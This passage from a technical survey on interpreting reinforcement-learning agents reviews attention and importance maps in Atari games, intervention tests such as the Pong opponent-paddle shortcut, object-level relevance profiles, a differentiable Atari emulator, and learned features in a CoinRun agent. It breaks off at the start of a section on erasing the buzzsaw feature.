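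They checked the maps in three ways. First, they pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest image without changing the game state, and the agent attended to it, turned and fired. Second, they computed blur maps in Ms. Pac-Man, which roughly matched one attention map for the policy and another for the value estimate. Third, they set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, and scores in four games stayed broadly the same. In these games, then, the agent can do without the low-weight regions, which addresses the worry that small weights could still matter when they multiply large values. This last check doesn't show that the agent needs the high-weight regions.

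### Rescaling without a sum

*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) adds attention to Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the original deep Q-network. In the resulting agent, Region-Sensitive Rainbow, the convolutional layers produce a 7-by-7 grid of features, and a small module computes two maps of weights over it. The agent multiplies the features at each location by their weight in each map and adds the two results. It doesn't sum across locations, so features from all 49 locations still reach the policy layers, some weaker than others.

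The agent beat the researchers' reimplementation of Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied with it in Pong. The gains ranged from 2 per cent in Enduro to 555 per cent in Space Invaders, but the largest gain is mostly due to a weak baseline. The reimplementation scored 3,001 in Space Invaders, while the original Rainbow, with four times as much training, had scored 18,789, close to the new agent's 19,670.

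Based on the filter sizes, each of the 49 locations in the 7-by-7 attention map depends on a 36-by-36-pixel patch of the 84-by-84 frame, and neighbouring patches overlap heavily. Yang and colleagues found that stretching the map over the screen put the highlights in the wrong places. They instead took the gradient of the highest attention score with respect to the pixels, so their published pictures are importance maps of the attention layer. They checked these maps only by eye. In Enduro, one map followed the player's car and the other followed cars further ahead. When 13 cars remained to be passed, the second map moved to the counter, but the agent's driving didn't noticeably change. Yang and colleagues take this as a glimpse of hidden reasoning, but the later layers may not have used the information from the counter.

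Free-Lunch Saliency (FLS), the method of Nikulin and colleagues, also rescales features, but its weights don't have to add up to 1. Its "Sparse" version keeps the standard convolutional layers and their wide patches. The "Dense" version uses smaller patches to get sharper maps, and sums over locations so that the model fits in memory. Nikulin and colleagues trained five agents of each kind with PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, and did the same for a version with the region-sensitive module. These are the average scores:

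| Game | No attention | Region-sensitive | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 583 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 605 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 3,851 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 3,943 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 1,670 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 2,562 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

Sparse FLS (Free-Lunch Saliency) barely lowered the agent's scores, though its Space Invaders scores varied by more than their average. The region-sensitive module no longer showed the advantage it had with Rainbow. Dense FLS gave the clearest importance maps but usually scored lower, and its small patches may not be the main reason for the lower scores. When Sparse FLS was changed to sum features across positions, its BeamRider score fell from 6,634 to 3,356, probably because the sum had no location codes to preserve those positions.

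### Smaller patches

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, try to get sharp maps without lowering the agent's score. Their first convolutional layers use filters that don't overlap, so each location depends only on its own square of 6 by 6 pixels. A single soft mask rescales these 196 locations while they still line up with the screen. Ordinary overlapping convolutions then mix information between locations, which helps the agent learn.

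Building in attention again appears to do little harm to performance. Over 57 games, the agent's summary scores were 944 and 157 per cent of human level, against 922 and 140 for the baseline. The paper labels the larger figure the median and the smaller one the mean, but the labels are probably swapped, since a few very high scores usually pull the mean up. Without the later convolutions, the figures dropped to 896 and 134.

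Pham and Cangelosi judged their maps by eye and report clear ones in all 57 games. In the maps of Mott and colleagues, they found highlights shifted away from the objects. In Space Invaders, for instance, the highlights were up and to the left of the enemies in one map and down and to the left in another. Pham and Cangelosi's design removes one source of error, because each highlighted square refers to definite pixels. A highlight that fits an object neatly is easier to read, but it may still have no bearing on the action.

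### Attended regions that change nothing

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, measured how often an attention layer highlights areas that don't affect the network's output. Their network steers a car from camera images and learned from recordings of human drivers, not from rewards. Its attention layer rescales features without summing them, much like the region-sensitive module. They grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and recorded whether the steering predictions got worse. In two collections of driving video, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs made no difference.

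Their explanation is that an attention layer has to pass on everything that might matter, and later layers determine what does. For example, it will highlight bushes at the roadside because road signs often stand there. The percentages come from one network on one task, and a black patch is an unusual input. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a highlighted region as a cause of the action until someone has tested it.

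A highlighted location may also carry information from elsewhere on the screen. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues, who rebuilt the region-sensitive agent in 2019, point out that when patches are wide, even a few attention weights scattered over the grid cover nearly the whole screen. They added a training penalty for spread-out attention, which concentrated the maps on fewer locations but did not narrow the patches. In most games, the penalty did not noticeably lower the score.

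Each grid location in Mott and colleagues' agent initially draws on a patch of about 20 by 20 pixels, but a recurrent layer mixes neighbouring locations at every time step. After 20 steps, information could have crossed the whole width of the grid. A location sharply highlighted on the paddle could therefore also contain information about the ball's earlier position, and the map would look the same whether or not it did.

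### Human gaze as a yardstick

Several groups have compared agents' maps with where people look. They use Atari-HEAD, which has eye-tracking records for 44 hours of human play on 16 games. The games advanced nearly frame by frame, which gave players time to look properly.

Nikulin and colleagues compared their attention maps with these records using shuffled AUC, the chance that a map gives a higher value to a point where the player looked in this frame than to a point where players looked in other frames. A perfect map scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Sparse FLS, the agent that played best, was near or below chance in four of five games (0.45 to 0.53) and reached 0.66 in Space Invaders. Dense FLS scored 0.58 to 0.70 in four games but only 0.42 in Space Invaders. No design was clearly the best. In Enduro, Sparse FLS came first on a simpler measure that doesn't correct for habitual gaze positions,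 so its map may have matched where players usually look without following their gaze from frame to frame.

A close match between an agent's importance map and human gaze would be weak evidence of what the agent has learned, because some of the similarity exists before training. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared blur maps of PPO agents with the predictions of a model trained on Atari-HEAD gaze. The correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards, so about half of the final similarity was there from the start. Untrained networks already respond to conspicuous shapes, which people also look at. The increase does seem related to skill, since similarity and game score rose together during training, with an average correlation of 0.81.

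Agents can attend to the right parts of the screen and still choose bad actions. Guo and colleagues collected frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps resembled human gaze more closely in these frames than in normal play. In one example, the agent attended to both Pac-Man and the ghost and then ran into the ghost. *CR-Eyes* (2026) reports that an agent with simulated eye movements similarly found its own character on the screen but played poorly.

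Gaze is also an incomplete record of what people use, because a player can remember a ghost's position or notice it from the corner of the eye. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained masks to keep only what was needed to predict human players' actions. Agents given these masked features scored about as well as agents with the full view, and significantly better than agents with masks based on gaze. An agent whose map differs from human gaze may therefore be using the same information as the player.

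### When attention limits what gets through

Attention has an advantage over importance maps if the layer actually blocks information: the highlighted regions may not matter, but the agent can't use what has been blocked. Rescaling a feature doesn't block it, because the next layer can multiply a feature that arrives at 4 per cent strength by 25. The sum in Mott and colleagues' agent restricts information much more tightly, and their test with small weights set to zero supports this, but the recurrent layer has already mixed the locations before the sum. The claim that the agent can't use blocked information is strongest when the layer drops locations entirely and each location depends on a small patch of the image.

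The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) cuts a 96-by-96 image into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. For each patch, an attention layer assigns weights that sum to one across all the patches, and the agent keeps the ten patches with the highest total weight. A small LSTM chooses the action from only the coordinates of these ten, 20 numbers in all. Because gradients can't pass through the selection, Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries out many variants and favours the best ones.

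Despite this restriction, the agent averaged 914 points in a car-racing game, compared with 865 for a PPO agent that received the full image. It also coped better with irrelevant changes, scoring 866 with altered road and grass colours, while the PPO agent fell to 505. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) extends the design by selecting object-like regions instead of square patches.

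Even this agent can use parts of the image that it doesn't highlight. Tang and colleagues replaced the background with random noise and trained new agents from scratch. These agents selected only patches of noise and never the road, yet averaged 577 points, probably because the positions of the noisy patches reveal where the road isn't. The voting stage takes the whole image as input, so its choice of patches can carry information about the ones it drops. The score rose from 452 with five patches to 660 with twenty, which is consistent with this explanation. A person who saw only the highlighted noise would have concluded that the agent was ignoring the road. Hard selection guarantees that the contents of the dropped patches never reach the controller directly, but unlike a bottleneck of named concepts, it doesn't label the information that does get through.

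## What a highlighted region does and does not show

Neither importance maps nor attention maps come with words, so the people who look at them supply their own. When a map of a Pong agent lights up around the ball just before the paddle moves down, a viewer will probably say that the agent moved down to meet the ball. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. The map highlights the pixels around the ball, so the agent's output depends on those pixels.
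2. The output depends on those pixels, so the agent represents the ball, meaning that some part of its network keeps track of where the ball is.
3. The agent represents the ball, so it moves for the reason a person would give, which is to meet the ball.

An agent's action may not depend on a highlighted region, because each kind of map uses its own formula for importance. For example, many of the regions highlighted in Kim and Canny's driving network had no effect on the steering.

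An agent's dependence on some pixels also doesn't show that it represents an object. The pixels around the ball include a bright spot and an edge at a particular position on the screen. An agent could respond to a bright spot at that position without tracking the ball anywhere else. To find out, researchers have to move the ball and check whether the agent's response follows it.

An agent that represents an object may still use it differently from a person. A map shows that something mattered but not how the agent used it, so the same highlight on an opponent fits an agent that watches the opponent to aim past it and one that does so for another purpose.

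### Forty-six claims and three tests

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers check this reasoning. It reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of map (gradients, blurring, object masking or built-in attention). Eleven of them used a map as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 such claims. All 46 treat a highlighted region as something the agent focuses on, and 40 also explain what the agent is doing. Only three include further evidence.

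Two of the three tested claims are from Annasamy and Sycara. They suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route, and the agent passed it by. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. The third is from Rupprecht and colleagues, who thought that their Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. In the several games they watched, it mostly died of suffocation. All three claims attribute a weakness to the agent. Nobody had tested a claim that credits an agent with a skill, such as aiming or planning ahead.

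The count depends heavily on one source, since 17 of the 46 claims, including the one about the counter in Enduro, come from Yang and colleagues' paper on a region-sensitive agent. The rate is still low when counted by paper, as two of the eleven papers tested at least one claim. The untested claims also include Greydanus and colleagues' account of the winning shot in Pong.

Some claims are hard to test. For example, Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove the claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. They recommend that researchers write such claims in a fixed form: a set of concepts is highlighted, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Researchers who use this form have to state a representation and a behaviour that others can check.

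### Changing the game instead of the picture

Making an importance map is a kind of experiment, because the map records what happens when pixels change. Atrey and colleagues argue that this is usually the wrong experiment for testing claims about objects and goals. They distinguish three kinds of intervention by what changes along with the pixels. The examples below apply their definitions to the concept "the ball is level with the agent's paddle" in Pong.

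| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Blur the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Move the ball and the paddle up by the same distance |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Move the paddle alone to test the effect of its height, which also takes it out of line with the ball |

Most importance maps rely on distorting the image, for example by blurring the ball. The game could never draw a blurred ball, and the agent's training has not prepared the network for one. A semantics-preserving change produces an image that the game could draw and leaves intact the concept that supposedly explains the behaviour. If the explanation is right, the map should stay much the same relative to the objects after such a change.

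Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a rewritten version of several Atari games that lets researchers set any part of the game state. They changed the state, had Toybox draw the new frame, and computed gradient, blur and object-masking maps for an actor-critic agent. They tested one claim about Breakout and two about Amidar.

#### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often open a narrow tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball get behind it and clear the upper rows. One of the best-known explanations of a game-playing agent is that it aims for these tunnels, and importance maps appear to support this. Atrey and colleagues show a frame in which the map strongly highlights the gap in the bricks.

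They mirrored the wall from left to right, which put the same tunnel on the other side, but the highlight did not move with it. Mirroring the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the highlight. They then slid the bricks sideways in small steps, and the highlight on the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Evidently the highlight depended on the tunnel's position, not only on its being a tunnel.

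If the map reflects what the agent has learned, this rules out the broad claim that the agent recognises and aims at tunnels in general. But an agent that always digs in the same place could still aim at that tunnel and have no response to its mirror image, which it has never seen. Atrey and colleagues measured how the map changed, not where the agent sent the ball, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels.

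#### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often highlighted as strongly as the player's figure. Since Amidar runs the same way every time, the agent might have learned to tell from the score how far it had got and to choose its moves accordingly.

Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps, replaced it at similar intervals with a random number from 1 to 200, froze it at a value between 0 and 200, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. They followed each altered game for 1,000 time steps and averaged over 50 runs.

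The changes lowered the agent's reward by differing amounts, mostly because the agent died earlier. Its actions therefore did depend on the score, as the highlight suggested. But the strength of the highlight hardly changed whether the agent was playing well or badly, so someone watching only the map would not have noticed that its play had got worse. For object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in highlight and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. For blur maps, it was between −0.10 and −0.02. Atrey and colleagues describe most of the object-masking correlations as not significant, although three of their four p-values are below 0.001. The small size of the correlations matters more, since even 0.274 accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

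#### The enemies in Amidar

Enemies seemed to light up when they came close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its highlight. They then moved the enemies closer or farther away and computed the maps again. If closeness causes the highlight, both comparisons should give clearly negative correlations. These are the correlations for blur maps:

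| Enemy | In recorded play | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For blur maps, all five enemies had a weak but statistically clear correlation in recorded play, so Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that there was no substantial correlation in either case is too strong for these maps. When the researchers set the distance themselves, a small correlation remained only for the first enemy. Something else that varied with distance, perhaps the player's location in the maze, probably produced the pattern in recorded play. For object-masking maps, the correlations in recorded play were positive for some enemies and negative for others, and they all lay between −0.07 and 0.04 when the researchers set the distance.

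Like the tunnel experiment, this one tests the map, not the agent's behaviour. An agent could avoid nearby enemies without its map showing it. The three case studies cover only one learning algorithm and two games, and Atrey and colleagues present them mainly as a demonstration of method. They recommend using importance maps to generate explanations and interventions on the game to test those explanations.

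### Pong without a visible opponent

In Atrey and colleagues' experiments, highlights were a poor guide to what the agent had learned. A Pong example shows that even a correct highlight can mislead people about the agent's reasons.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports importance maps for agents trained on Pong with two common algorithms, PPO and DQN (deep Q-network). The maps highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. A human player would want to know where all three are, because the aim is to meet the ball and send it where the opponent can't reach it.

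The researchers then made the opponent invisible without changing how it played. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, and the agents often failed even to reach the ball. The ball and the agent's paddle looked the same as before, so an agent that followed the ball should still have been able to return it.

The likely explanation is that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle at every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent. An agent can therefore work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and may even do better that way because the ball flickers on the screen. The researchers discovered this shortcut in a different agent that decides through named concepts. Its rules compared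 the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

If the pixel-based agents use the same shortcut, the maps correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle as important, and the mistake was to assume that the agents used it for aiming. Maps computed on ordinary frames could not easily have exposed this mistake, because they would highlight the paddle whether the agents used it for aiming or for the shortcut.

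#### Could the unfamiliar picture be to blame?

An agent trained on Pong has never seen a screen without an opponent. Its network might produce bad actions on such a screen even if the agent had always followed the ball, so the fall in score does not by itself prove that the agent used the shortcut.

This is a serious possibility, because agents can fail when only the colours in a picture change. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) turned the paddle and ball in Breakout red, and a PPO agent's score dropped from 391 to 4. In Boxing, turning the player's boxer red took the score from 99 to −1, although neither change removes information a player needs.

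A second version of Pong keeps the opponent visible. The opponent moves as usual while the ball is travelling towards it, but stands still once it has returned the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) built this version by overwriting the console's memory, as they explain in *HackAtari*. The game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places. Changing one has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next time step, so they change the other. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, their software keeps resetting that value to the paddle's height when it last hit the ball.

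In this version, the opponent's height stops tracking the ball when the agent most needs to know where the ball is, but nothing is missing or oddly coloured. A PPO agent's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Another PPO agent, trained on the altered game, reached 18.1, so the game isn't too hard to play. A few human players, who had practised only on the original, scored −13.7 before the change and −12.2 after it.

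Blüml and colleagues repeated the test with six agents trained on 200 million frames, twenty times as many as in *HackAtari*. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of the deep Q-network, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

| Agent | Original Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
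| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

More training did not remove the problem. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, while IMPALA's score barely changed, so learning Pong from pixels doesn't always produce the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues suggested several reasons for the difference, including the way IMPALA gathers its data, but did not test them.

Keeping the opponent on screen but motionless rules out a missing object as the explanation. It doesn't rule out unfamiliarity altogether, since the agents had also rarely seen a ball fly past a paddle that doesn't follow it. No experiment can completely avoid this, because separating two things that almost always move together in training means showing the agent an arrangement it has rarely seen. But an agent that relied only on the ball would not be affected by what the opponent did while the ball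 approached, so the fall in performance is good evidence that these agents rely on the opponent's position.

This result is weaker evidence that the agents ignore the ball. In the *HackAtari* test, a random player scored −20.1 on the altered game. If the opponent reached 21 points each time, the random player won about one point per game and the PPO agent about eight. The PPO agent must have got useful information from elsewhere, and the ball is the obvious candidate.

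### Adding up relevance by object

Beylier and colleagues accept much of this criticism, and cite the finding that only 7 per cent of claims had experimental support. In response, they add up the relevance for each object and use these totals in experiments. They compare agents trained under controlled conditions, follow the totals through training, check them against behaviour and repeat the analysis with other kinds of map.

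They call their measure the hierarchical attention profile. Despite the name, it doesn't need an attention layer, because they compute it by passing relevance back through the trained network. The method has two stages. It starts by finding how much each of the 512 units in the last hidden layer contributes to the output, and keeps the units $S$ that together account for 90 per cent. It then passes relevance from each kept unit back to the pixels. For an object $o_j$ made up of the pixels $P_{o_j}$, the profile is

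$$h(o_j)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k^{(\text{output})}(x)\,R_j^{(k)}(x),\qquad R_j^{(k)}(x)=\sum_{p\in P_{o_j}}R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

Here $R_k^{(\text{output})}$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, $R_p^{(k)}$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to that unit, and $X$ is a set of 50 labelled observations. Suppose two units have relevance 3 and 1. The first draws 0.6 of its relevance from the ball and 0.2 from the paddle, and the second draws 0.1 from the ball and 0.7 from the paddle. The ball gets 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the paddle gets 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.3. The ball therefore has 59 per cent of the two objects' total, and the paddle has 41 per cent.

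Beylier and colleagues use the same 50 observations throughout training, so if the ball's share rises, the network must have changed. This partly addresses the worry that maps merely trace edges or large, bright objects, because these features stay the same from one measurement to the next.

#### Four algorithms on the same games

Their first case study compares ten agents for each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A2C is an actor-critic method, and QR-DQN is a variant of the deep Q-network. Early in training, all the Breakout agents shifted relevance from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved much. Later, the bricks' share of relevance rose back to about 60 per cent in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed around 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents.

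The researchers checked this against behaviour by changing the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is stronger evidence than a map alone, because the researchers could identify from the profile which agents would fail, and the control shows that the failures depended on where the colours changed.

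Beylier and colleagues also found a probable cause, which is the size of the buffer that stores the past play from which DQN and QR-DQN learn. When they increased it from 100 steps to a million, the bricks' share rose from about 25 to about 60 per cent. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was less clear for QR-DQN.

These results may not hold for every agent trained with the same algorithm. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN agent scored 144, compared with 123 on the original game. Beylier and colleagues count the training settings as part of the algorithm, and their buffer experiment shows how much one setting can matter.

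In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar profiles than agents trained with different algorithms. The separation between the groups ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the games, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

#### Three versions of Pong

For the second case study, Beylier and colleagues wrote their own Pong and trained A2C agents on three versions of it. One had a single ball, and another added a second ball that earned nothing. In the third, the agent also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it.

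The profiles changed with the rewards. When the second ball earned no points, agents relied mainly on the first ball, though the second kept some relevance. They relied mainly on the second ball when it earned points. The two groups of 50 agents were almost completely separate, scoring 0.97 on the same scale.

To test behaviour, the researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share in their profile, and agents trained with the useless second ball still sometimes went for it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change this pattern. The match between profile and behaviour is not very surprising, since the same rewards shaped both, and anyone could have seen the preference by watching the agents play.

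This Pong also reproduces the problem Delfosse and colleagues discovered, because the program places the opponent's paddle at the height of the first ball. Relevance on that paddle could mean that the agent is avoiding the opponent or that it is inferring the ball's position from the paddle. The profile adds the relevance to the opponent's total in both cases, so only another intervention could distinguish them.

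#### A simulated arm

The last case study moves from video games to a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints. PPO agents control the arm using images and proprioception, information about the arm's position and movement. In one task, the agent uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Relevance first rose for proprioception while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, then shifted to vision when parking the car began to provide most of the reward.

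In the other task, a screen shows a colour and the agent has to press the matching button. Agents relied more on proprioception than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, since the buttons never moved. They trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, and these agents placed significantly more relevance on the buttons in the image (p = 0.009).

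The result fits the suspicion, but it could also reflect a difference in skill. Agents with fixed buttons had mastered the task, with an average score of 76.4, while those with moving buttons mostly had not, averaging only −4.5. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and see whether it reached for the old position.

#### What the profile can express

The main findings held when Beylier and colleagues replaced relevance propagation with three other kinds of map. In their version of Pong, however, those maps placed more than 60 per cent of the importance on the background, which a profile limited to named objects omits.

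The method also requires someone to decide in advance which objects count and to label their pixels. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relational features such as distances and speeds are harder to label. This matters for explanation because the reasons people give are usually relations. "The ball is above the paddle" involves two objects, but a profile only has a separate number for each. The profile therefore improves the evidence about which objects an agent relies on, but the behavioural tests are still needed to show why.

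### A known mechanism for testing maps

All these experiments test maps indirectly, by checking whether the agent's behaviour or the map changes as an explanation predicts. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console to make a direct test possible. They took the idea from a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor and got results that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised. That chip was a MOS 6502, and the Atari 2600 contains a cheaper version of it.

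The obstacle is that gradient-based maps need small changes in the input to cause small changes in the output, and a digital machine works in jumps. Maier and colleagues get round this by rewriting each operation so that it gives the same result as before but also has a usable gradient. To read the byte at address $a$ from memory $r$, for example, the program multiplies every byte by 0 except the one it wants, which it multiplies by 1, and adds up the products:

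$$\operatorname{peek}(r,a)=\sum_i [\,i=a\,]\,r_i = r_a$$

The sum equals the byte, and its gradient points only to that byte. For yes-or-no decisions, the program uses the exact result when it runs forwards and a smooth approximation when it computes gradients backwards. Maier and colleagues prove that this leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged. They built two versions in different programming languages, and both matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games they tested.

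Maier and colleagues use Space Invaders for their demonstration, where the joystick moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen. An ordinary gradient from the screen back to the joystick is exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number that selects a column, and the selection has no gradient. A map based on this gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect on the picture. Maier and colleagues replaced the selection with a version that blends neighbouring columns. The gradient for pushing right then fell entirely on the cannon. In the reverse direction, the values for moving the cannon right were +35.7 for the right push, −35.7 for the left push and 0 for up and down.

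Because the wiring is known, we can tell which of these two maps is correct. But the researchers could repair the failed map only because they also knew which operation blocked the gradient and what to replace it with. Nobody knows this in advance for a trained network. True derivatives in a digital machine are zero or undefined, so the gradients used here are substitutes that depend partly on how the designers chose to smooth each operation.

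This mechanism belongs to the console, so it contains no policy, learned features or anything that corresponds to an agent's reasons. A method that fails on the console is demonstrably flawed, but one that succeeds there could still fail on a neural network, because training may have spread a single quantity, such as the ball's height, over hundreds of units.

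## Features learned inside convolutional agents

An importance map relates a network's input pixels to its output. Researchers can also look at the activations in between to find out whether an agent represents an object like a ball. They search for features, which are parts of the activations that respond to some pattern, such as a coin or the edge of a platform.

The simplest candidate for a learned feature is a single channel, the small image that one filter produces. But a pattern may be spread over several channels. Suppose channel A has the value 2 at both coins and white squares, while channel B has the value 2 at white squares and 0 at coins. Neither channel is high only at coins, but A minus B is 2 at coins and 0 at white squares. A weighted combination of channels like this is called a direction, and a single channel is a direction with all its weight on one channel.

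*Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) defines a circuit as a subset of a model's components, together with their connections, that implements a specific function. For example, a circuit containing a channel that marks where the coin is would also include the filters that detect the coin and the later weights through which its position affects the next jump.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), visualising activations generates hypotheses about which signals matter, and intervening on the activations tests them. A name given to a feature is also a hypothesis that intervention can test.

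### How channels get their names

The most direct way to see what a channel responds to is to record a few thousand observations, run them through the network, and cut out the patches where the channel is most active. If all the patches show a coin, researchers call it a coin channel. But these patches show only the strongest responses, and the channel may also respond weakly to many other things. Network Dissection automates the naming for image networks. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes it as measuring how well hidden units line up with visual concepts.

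To find directions, researchers often use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They write the activations as a table $X$ with one row for every position in every observation and one column per channel, then look for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product comes close to it:

$$X \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a direction, and $W$ records how strongly each position expresses it. For example, three positions with activations (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) need only two directions, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), because the second position's activations are twice the first's. Because no entry in $W$ or $H$ is negative, the directions cannot cancel each other, which tends to make them easier to name. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split activations into many rarely active directions, serve the same purpose in larger models.

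A third method creates an example by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make a chosen channel more active. For networks that classify photographs, the resulting images often contain recognisable textures and parts of objects, but the method has worked much less well for game-playing agents.

### Coins and saws in CoinRun

In 2020, researchers published a detailed study of an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must get past enemies, lava and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates every level at random. The agent sees one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The shade of two small squares in the corner shows the agent's speed, so it needs no memory. The only reward is for reaching the coin, so the value function estimates the discounted probability of finishing the level.

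The researchers found readable features mainly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. They named 16 NMF directions based on each direction's strongest examples. One was named "coin", another "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one name ended in a question mark. The coin direction also responded to the speed display when the agent was running to the right at full speed. Coins never appear in that part of the screen, so later layers can separate the two signals by position, but a person who read only the label would miss the speed signal.

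Synthetic images for layers beyond the first showed only clouds of colour. Shifting the image during optimisation, penalising extreme colours and retraining the agent on randomly drawn characters made no noticeable difference. The researchers think the agent recognises objects from small groups of pixels. Such shortcuts work on the game's images, but the optimisation searches all possible images, where the same pixel groups need not represent those objects.

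#### From features to the value estimate

A feature may respond to coins without affecting anything. To see which features mattered, the researchers divided the value estimate among the activations of the hidden layer with a method called integrated gradients. If $A$ is the layer's activations and $F$ is the rest of the network, the attribution is

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\,d\alpha \;\odot\; A$$

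The integral averages the gradient as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values. Suppose the value estimate rises one-for-one with a single unit's activation until that activation reaches 1, then stays flat, and the unit's actual activation is 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, so a plain gradient would attribute nothing to the unit. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives 1, which is the unit's contribution. The attributions add up to $F(A)-F(0)$.

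Applying NMF to these attributions instead of the activations gave more useful directions, because it favoured features whose responses affected the value. The researchers then coloured the game screen by feature, with one picture for contributions that raised the value and another for those that lowered it.

This display showed the causes of some odd jumps in the value estimate. At one point the estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature. At another it fell from 94 to 85 per cent, mainly because the agent's own grey-blue figure, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature. These errors, which the researchers call "hallucinations", were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. An importance map would have highlighted the same places, but it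 could not have shown that scenery had activated the coin feature.

The sign of an attribution is harder to interpret. A buzzsaw sometimes had a positive attribution in one place and a negative one right beside it. The researchers suspect that the network can divide an effect arbitrarily among features that usually appear together. If the end of a level should add 2 per cent to the value, the network could add 1 per cent for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Both versions give the same total in ordinary levels, so a negative score for the wall doesn't mean that walls are bad for the agent.

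#### Erasing the buzzsaw feature

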